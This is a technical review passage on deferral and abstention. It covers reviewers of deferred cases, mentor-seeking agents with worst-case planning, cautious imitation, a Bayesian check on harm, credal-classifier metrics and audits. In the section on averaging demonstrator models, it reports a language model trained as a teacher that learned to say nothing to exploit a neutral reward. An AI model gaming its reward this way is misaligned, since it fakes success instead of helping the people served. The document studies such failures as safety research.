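Deferral can give people the wrong prior by sending them a disproportionate share of cases from rare classes. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. On a set of tweets, making one class scarce in training raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%. Abstaining on prior-dependent cases probably has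 a similar effect, because a prior matters most where counts are low.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some saw equal numbers of both kinds, and others saw mostly one kind. Those with a heavily unequal mix were less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was. Exploratory analyses suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up, as students do in multiple-choice tests. Telling reviewers what mix to expect might help.

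The participants needed no expertise, and the researchers had removed poor images, so the effect on a radiologist could be larger or smaller. But the effect undermines the usual assumption that a person's error rate is the same no matter which cases the system defers.

Hemmer and colleagues (2023), as reported by Pesenti and colleagues, found that people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. But Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that showing people the model's prediction pulled their judgement towards it. Showing a range of probabilities might have the same effect, or it might make people more willing to use their own knowledge. We can't tell which from these experiments, because they looked at the mix of cases and at single predictions. Until someone tests ranges, it would be cautious to ask reviewers for a first judgement before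 showing them the range.

### Agents that ask a mentor

An agent that acts repeatedly can make mistakes it cannot undo, so it may have to defer before it knows much. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing indicates which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result by trial and error.

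Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about agents that explore enough to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. If such an agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more.

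Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent has a prior over world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. At each step, the agent adds world-models to a set, most probable first, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across that set (Γ-maximin).

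Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A bold plan has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 under them, and a safe plan has 0.5 under all three. The bold plan has the better average, 0.69. With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.85, it also considers the second and chooses the safe plan.

To decide whether to defer, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if the mentor's reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. This resembles the comparison in learning to defer, except that the agent uses the worst case for its own reward.

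Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also limit the chance that the agent itself ever causes an event that has never happened before. The limit is

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The constant c comes from a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can separate the two models before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent never stops considering the second. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, though it must belong to a class of events that the agent's models can compute.

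The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than 10⁻¹¹. Letting the mentor act alone at first would raise the weight of the true model. But the agent is impractical because nobody can compute its posterior except for very simple sets of models.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

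*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the reward and has the agent imitate a human demonstrator. The imitator keeps a model of the demonstrator if the model's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. It takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of the kept models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

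Suppose two models remain. In one, the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. In the other, each direction has probability 0.5. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. It asks only because the models disagree. If both gave each direction a probability of 0.5, the demonstrator would be harder to predict, but the imitator would never ask.

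If w is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The expected sum of the cubes of all the asking probabilities is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

so the asking has to die down eventually. The bound is very loose. With two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, it is about 5 × 10³¹.

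A toy example went much better. An imitator with about half a million models chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. A client needed a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the real decisions. However, the true demonstrator was always one of the models, and the researchers name this assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses.

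Taking the lowest probability also prevents a problem with averaging. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reward-seeking agent that must stay close to a Bayesian average of demonstrator models. In new situations, the average can't rule out actions the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them some probability, which the agent can exploit. The researchers trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student and limited how far it could depart from its original behaviour. It learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies earned a neutral score. Replacing the average with the cautious imitator would prevent this in theory, but nobody knows how to approximate that imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe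 is possible without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check on an agent's actions. The check keeps a set of plausible theories of the world, chosen by the same α rule as the imitator's models, and calculates the probability of harm under each. It blocks an action if any of these probabilities is above a threshold. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest of the calculated probabilities.

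The check was tested on a simulated machine that had ten possible actions and exploded if a reward was too high. The true theory was one of 1,024 that were equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The check blocked almost every action when α was close to 0. It blocked few when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a check that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully because it applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of an explosion.

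Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Someone has to define harm precisely enough to calculate its probability, search for the worst plausible theory while the agent waits, and correct for errors in the estimates. Some theories may also treat harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data there is. A theory that predicts when harm occurs is especially hard to separate from one that predicts when the records show harm, because the two agree until something goes wrong with the records.

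These guarantees all require the true model to have positive prior weight, and their strength depends on how much. Suppose α is 0.00001. If one analyst's prior gives the true model a weight of one in a thousand, the guarantee holds with probability at least 99%. If another's gives it one in a million, there is no guarantee. The guarantee now depends on the choice of prior, as the answer did before, and nobody can check how strong it is because nobody knows which model is true.

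### What works in practice

More limited methods already run on real systems or come with guarantees for finite data. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan with lower expectations over a set of models, for problems of finite size. *Learning When to Stop* describes an imitator that compares its policy with a few others that also fit the demonstrations, and stops at the first disagreement. The comparison policies only need to be drawn suitably at random. If 99 of them and the expert's policy were all drawn from the same distribution, the expert's would be the first to disagree at most 1% of the time, so a small number of comparisons is enough however long the task is. The method needs recordings of the situations an expert meets in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions.

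Plaut reports tests of agents that ask for help in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the data equally well. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went right. Asking for help when the most probable action had a low probability improved the results somewhat, but asking when an ensemble disagreed was no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that moving one small object is too subtle a change for such methods. Another possible reason is that all the members of the ensemble had learned to go right and so rarely disagreed.

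In a second experiment, 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools. Detailed instructions to quit in risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the gain may come partly from the reminder to be careful.

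## Checking whether the abstentions catch errors

Abstaining on prior-dependent cases catches errors only if the classifier would have been wrong on many of them. An analyst can check this using test cases whose true classes are known. For each case, including those where the system abstains, the analyst records the most probable class under one prior, then compares how often these classes are correct for stable and prior-dependent cases.

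### Measures for answers with several classes

Corani and Zaffalon describe the performance of a credal classifier with four numbers:

- coverage
- accuracy on the cases that receive a single class
- set accuracy, which is how often the returned set contains the true class when the classifier returns several
- the average number of classes in those sets

Set accuracy means little without the average set size, because a classifier that always returned every class would have a set accuracy of 100%. Neither number is informative when there are only two classes.

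A single score makes classifiers easier to compare. Discounted accuracy gives a set of m classes a score of 1/m if it contains the true class and 0 if it doesn't. For a classifier that always returns one class, this is ordinary accuracy.

Corani and Antonucci use two imaginary doctors to show that discounted accuracy doesn't account for risk. Every patient is either healthy or ill. The first doctor guesses at random and scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second always says "healthy or ill" and scores 1/2 every time. Both average 1/2, but if a hospital's income depended on the score, a manager who dislikes risk would prefer the second doctor, because the income would be certain.

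Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derive a score that combines an objective part with the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Researchers commonly use two versions, which apply a curve to the discounted accuracy x:

u65 = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80 = 2.2x − 1.2x²

The names refer to the value of a correct set of two classes, 0.65 or 0.80. (A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper has the two formulas the wrong way round.)

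| Classes in a set that contains the truth | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

With two classes, each of these scores is equivalent to a fixed loss d for abstaining in Chow's rule. Giving the answer "healthy or ill" a score of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.35, and a score of 0.80 corresponds to d = 0.2. Discounted accuracy corresponds to d = 0.5, at which abstaining never improves the expected score. Abstaining on a group of cases therefore raises u65 only if the classifier would guess fewer than 65% of them correctly.

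The argument from risk is weak for a system that handles many cases. Over 10,000 patients, the guessing doctor would score about 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the hospital's income would be nearly certain with either doctor. A better reason to give "healthy or ill" extra credit is that somebody can then order another test, and the right amount of credit depends on what that test costs. Corani and Antonucci recommend choosing the utility with the decision-maker and treat u65 and u80 as two reasonable examples.

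These scores also count all errors as equally bad. Corani and Mignatti note that overlooking a marmot burrow is probably worse than predicting one that isn't there, but they knew of no way to score credal classifiers with unequal losses. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) presents a later score that covers single predictions as well as credal sets and lets the user choose how to trade accuracy against precision.

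### Results on public data sets

The classical evidence comes from Corani and Antonucci's study of 40 data sets, which have 57 to 12,960 cases and two to ten classes. The study covers two ways of averaging the same small Bayesian networks. In each network, the features depend on the class and on one chosen feature, so there is one network per feature. BMA-AODE weights the networks by their posterior probabilities, and COMP-AODE smooths the weights logarithmically. The table also includes the naive credal classifier, which Corani and Zaffalon ran on 18 data sets, using half of each for training.

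| | BMA-AODE | COMP-AODE | Naive credal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a single class | 94% | 99% | 91% |
| Accuracy on stable cases | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Accuracy on prior-dependent cases | 52% | 47% | 48% |
| Set accuracy | 90% | 95% | 84% |
| Average number of classes in a set | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The two accuracy rows describe the ordinary single-prior classifier. The set figures for the naive credal classifier leave out two-class data sets, so they look worse than they would if they covered the same data sets as the other figures.

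All three classifiers were at least 31 percentage points less accurate on the prior-dependent cases. Corani and Zaffalon found a drop on all 18 of their data sets.

BMA-AODE's abstentions catch about 15% of its errors. Out of 1,000 cases, it abstains on 60, of which it would have got about 29 wrong. It answers the other 940 and gets about 160 wrong. Abstaining therefore raises its accuracy from 81% to 83%. The same calculation gives an error share of about 23% for the naive credal classifier and 3% for COMP-AODE. These shares are rough because the figures behind them are averages over data sets of very different sizes.

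BMA-AODE's sets score better or worse than its single guesses depending on how much credit a correct set receives. A correct set has a discounted accuracy of at most 1/2, so sets that contain the true class 90% of the time score at most 0.45, less than the 0.52 for single guesses. Under u65 and u80, the sets score higher than the guesses, generally by 10% to 40% on the prior-dependent cases. Over all cases, the gain is about 1% under u65 and 2% under u80.

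Far fewer answers depend on the prior, a choice that is hard to justify, with COMP-AODE than with BMA-AODE, but overall accuracy hardly changes. Out of 1,000 cases, BMA-AODE makes about 189 errors and COMP-AODE about 184. Errors among the stable cases rise from about 160 to 178, so a system that uses COMP-AODE needs another reason to abstain if it is to catch many errors.

The lower sensitivity doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Corani, Antonucci and De Rosa, in *Compression-based AODE Classifiers*, compared COMP-AODE with ordinary AODE, which gives all the models equal weight. COMP-AODE was more accurate on 14 of the 40 data sets, less accurate on 11 and equally accurate on 15. Its probabilities were better on 23 and worse on 5.

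A system can catch more errors by abstaining more often, but it then also abstains on more cases that it would have got right. When Corani and Zaffalon dropped the assumption that values were missing at random, the naive credal classifier answered only a third of cases, with 92% accuracy. Its abstentions caught about 87% of naive Bayes's errors. However, naive Bayes was right on 74% of the cases where the credal classifier abstained, and for those cases the credal classifier returned sets of six classes on average.

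### The marmot study

Corani and Mignatti's study of marmot burrows examines a single problem in more detail. The data cover 9,429 cells of 10 by 10 metres, of which 436 (4.6%) contain burrows. Corani and Mignatti drew 30 training sets at each of several sizes, from 30 to 1,500 cells, and tested the classifiers on 1,000 other cells.

The three experts were two scientists who had published on the species and a master's student who had helped collect the data. They disagreed most about whether slope matters. One put the probability at 0.5, another at 0.70 to 0.95 and the third at 0.05 to 0.10. Corani and Mignatti used the lowest and highest of these figures, so the experts' range for slope was 0.05 to 0.95, as wide as the range for near-ignorance. The experts were closer on altitude, with a combined range of 0.80 to 0.95. With all 9,429 cells as training data, the posterior probability that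 slope matters was 1.00 under every prior.

| Set of priors | Share of prior-dependent cases | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| One chance of inclusion shared by all covariates | 2% to 8% | About 60% |
| Experts' ranges | Intermediate | About 60% |
| A separate chance for each covariate | Highest | About 70% |

Under the narrowest set, with one shared chance, accuracy was above 90% on the stable cases. Always answering "no burrow" would be right on about 95% of all cells, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Still, 60% accuracy with two classes is not much better than tossing a coin.

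The abstentions probably caught a larger share of the errors than they did on the public data sets. Overall accuracy ranged from 93% to 97%. If the least accurate classifiers also had the most prior-dependent cases, as one would expect, abstaining under the narrowest set caught between a quarter and a half of the errors.

The three accuracies also help to explain why u65 and u80 rank the sets differently. Under u65, an abstention scores 0.65, which is more than guessing scores on average at 60% accuracy but less than it scores at 70%. The narrowest set scored best under u65 and the widest scored worst. Under u80, abstaining beats guessing for all three sets, which favours the set that abstains most often. The widest set scored best under u80 once there were at least 60 training cells. The experts' set never came first under either score, which puzzled Corani and Mignatti. They suggest this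 is partly because both scores ignore that overlooking a burrow is the more serious error.

### Would a confidence threshold catch the same errors?

A simpler possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that prior-dependent cases tend to lie near the decision boundary, where any classifier makes many errors. When the top two classes have nearly equal posterior probabilities, a small change in the posterior is enough to change which one is more probable. A two-class classifier with accurate probabilities is right on about 55% of the cases that it scores between 50% and 60%. Abstaining on those cases would produce a drop like the ones in these studies without using a set of priors.

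On the Spect data set, a score threshold would have picked out many of the prior-dependent cases. Every case that scored below 75% was prior-dependent, and Corani and Zaffalon report that naive Bayes did no better than random guessing on them.

Corani and Zaffalon also acknowledge that naive Bayes with a threshold could reproduce the credal classifier's decisions if the range of posteriors were equally wide for every case. In practice, the width varies.

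They compared stable and prior-dependent cases with similar naive Bayes scores. Among cases that scored above 90%, naive Bayes was right on 94% of the stable ones and 54% of the prior-dependent ones. Low confidence is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But only 1.5% of these high-scoring cases were prior-dependent. In 1,000 high-scoring cases, abstaining on the 15 prior-dependent ones would avoid about 7 errors and leave about 59 errors among the rest.

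Comparing cases with equal confidence doesn't show which method catches more errors at equal coverage. A credal classifier and a threshold that each refuse 9% of cases could catch the same number of errors, even if they refuse partly different cases. None of these studies reports how many errors each method catches at equal coverage. Corani and Antonucci leave a rigorous comparison with a threshold to future research. Corani and Mignatti say that prior-dependent cases are hard to spot from a model average's posterior, but they base this on earlier experiments.

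Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, tested credal classifiers against thresholds on problems where one case can have several labels, such as the emotions in a piece of music. They reduced the training data, removed labels or replaced them with wrong ones. In most of these experiments, the credal classifiers abstained more when they had less data, while classifiers with a fixed threshold did not. With one type of classifier, the threshold led to more abstentions as the training data grew. When the researchers deliberately reversed labels, the two approaches performed about equally well.

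However, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke chose the width of the credal set and the threshold separately, so the methods made predictions for different shares of the labels. For example, with 80% of the emotion labels missing, a narrow credal set made predictions for about 80% of the test labels and gained about 5% in correct predictions over the ordinary classifier, which made predictions for all of them. A threshold that allowed predictions for the same share might have gained as much. The experiments with robustness values and neural networks compare methods across all levels of coverage, but most of those methods don't isolate the effect of the prior.

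There is good evidence that prior-dependent cases are hard to classify, but very little evidence that testing for them catches more errors than using a threshold at the same coverage.

### An audit

An analyst can make the missing comparison on their own data if they have labelled test cases that were not used to train the classifier or choose the set of priors.

If the credal classifier abstains on 60 of 1,000 cases, the analyst ranks all the cases by the ordinary classifier's score, takes the 60 lowest and counts the errors in both groups of 60. Rabanser and Papernot include this plain score as a baseline because Jaeger and colleagues (2023) found it hard to beat. The analyst doesn't need to correct an overconfident classifier first, because any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same 60 cases at the bottom.

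Only the cases that one method refuses and the other answers can show which method catches more errors. Suppose both methods refuse the same 40 cases, and each refuses 20 more that the other answers. Of the 20 that only the credal classifier refuses, 10 are errors, and of the 20 that only the threshold refuses, 8 are errors. The credal classifier catches two more errors, but chance could easily produce that difference. Distinguishing an error rate of 50% from one of 40% takes about 200 cases of each kind, and therefore a test set of about 10,000. More than half of Corani and Antonucci's data sets have fewer than 500 cases.

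The analyst can also check whether the set of priors adds information to the score by training one small model to predict the classifier's errors from the score alone, and another to predict them from the score and the lower probability. If the second model does no better on new cases, the set of priors isn't helping to find errors. Rabanser and Papernot use a similar test to see how much better a classifier could rank its own errors.

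A system that returns sets of classes needs a different comparison. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) compares a set-valued classifier with a reject option by adjusting the loss from rejecting until both methods include the true class equally often. The analyst can do the same and check which method includes fewer classes on average.

**Varying the width of the set.** The comparison should cover several widths, for example s = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in the imprecise Dirichlet model. At each increase in width, the analyst looks at the additional cases on which the classifier abstains. Suppose it abstains on 50 of 1,000 cases with a narrow set and on 200 with a wider one, and its guesses would be 60% accurate on the 50 and 70% accurate on the 200. The 150 additional cases then contain 110 correct guesses, so accuracy on them is 73%. Abstaining on them reduces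 the total loss if the loss from each abstention is 0.2, but not if it is 0.35, the value that u65 implies. The analyst should choose the width on separate data, because the best of several widths on one test set will look better than it is.

A system can answer most cases overall but rarely answer those from a particular group. Using a set of priors makes this likely, because the prior matters most where there are few training cases, as in the 6-to-4 sample.

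The analyst should therefore calculate, for each class and each relevant group, the share of cases refused and how often the classifier's guesses on those cases would have been right. Suppose the system refuses 5% of 900 patients at a large clinic and 30% of 100 at a small one. Coverage is still 92.5%. If the guesses would have been right for 55% of the refused patients at the large clinic and 80% at the small one, the system is refusing many patients at the small clinic whom it would have classified correctly. These figures are imprecise for small groups, since 24 correct guesses out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 90%.

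Cases with missing information can also form such a group. Corani and Zaffalon used 736 eucalyptus records, sorted into five grades, to test the version of the naive credal classifier that makes no assumption about why values are missing. It abstained on 35% of cases but was only 60% accurate on the rest, while naive Bayes was 62% accurate on all cases. They traced the problem to 35 test cases that lacked a value for the trees' vigour. The classifier returned all five grades for each of these, although the version that assumes values are missing at random classified them correctly. When Corani and Zaffalon limited the missing value to five of its seven possible levels, the first version gave a single correct grade for 32 of the 35.

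The choice of prior matters less as training cases accumulate, even if the population has changed since those cases were collected. A large but outdated training set can therefore make almost every classification the same under all the priors considered. The classifier will then rarely abstain, though it may be wrong about current cases. Test cases from the same outdated source won't reveal these errors.

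Corani and Zaffalon show how badly this can go by predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their voting records. They deleted two votes from about a quarter of the records. In the training data, they deleted the votes of members of one party who had a certain voting pattern, and in the test data, those of members of the other party who had voted the opposite way on those two questions.

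| Treatment of missing votes | Single class, old data | Accuracy, old data | Single class, new data | Accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed missing at random | 90% | 94% | 100% | 71% |
| No assumption | 50% | 100% | 55% | 99% |

The "old data" columns come from cross-validation on the training data. The version that assumed votes were missing at random stopped abstaining when its accuracy fell, and the cross-validation results did not show that this would happen. The version without the assumption stayed accurate, and on the new cases where it abstained, naive Bayes was right only 37% of the time. The example is deliberately extreme, because the reason for the missing votes changes completely between the two data sets.

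Neural networks' confidence scores can fail in a similar way. Rabanser and Papernot tested an image classifier on increasingly corrupted pictures and a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. As the change grew more severe, the networks' accuracy at a given coverage (the share of cases answered) fell further below the best possible, so refusing low-scoring cases became less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones.

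The audit should therefore include cases from a later period or another site. If accuracy on the answered cases falls while coverage stays the same or rises, the system is not abstaining where the change has made it unreliable. The analyst can track coverage without labels, but needs a labelled sample of the new cases to measure accuracy.
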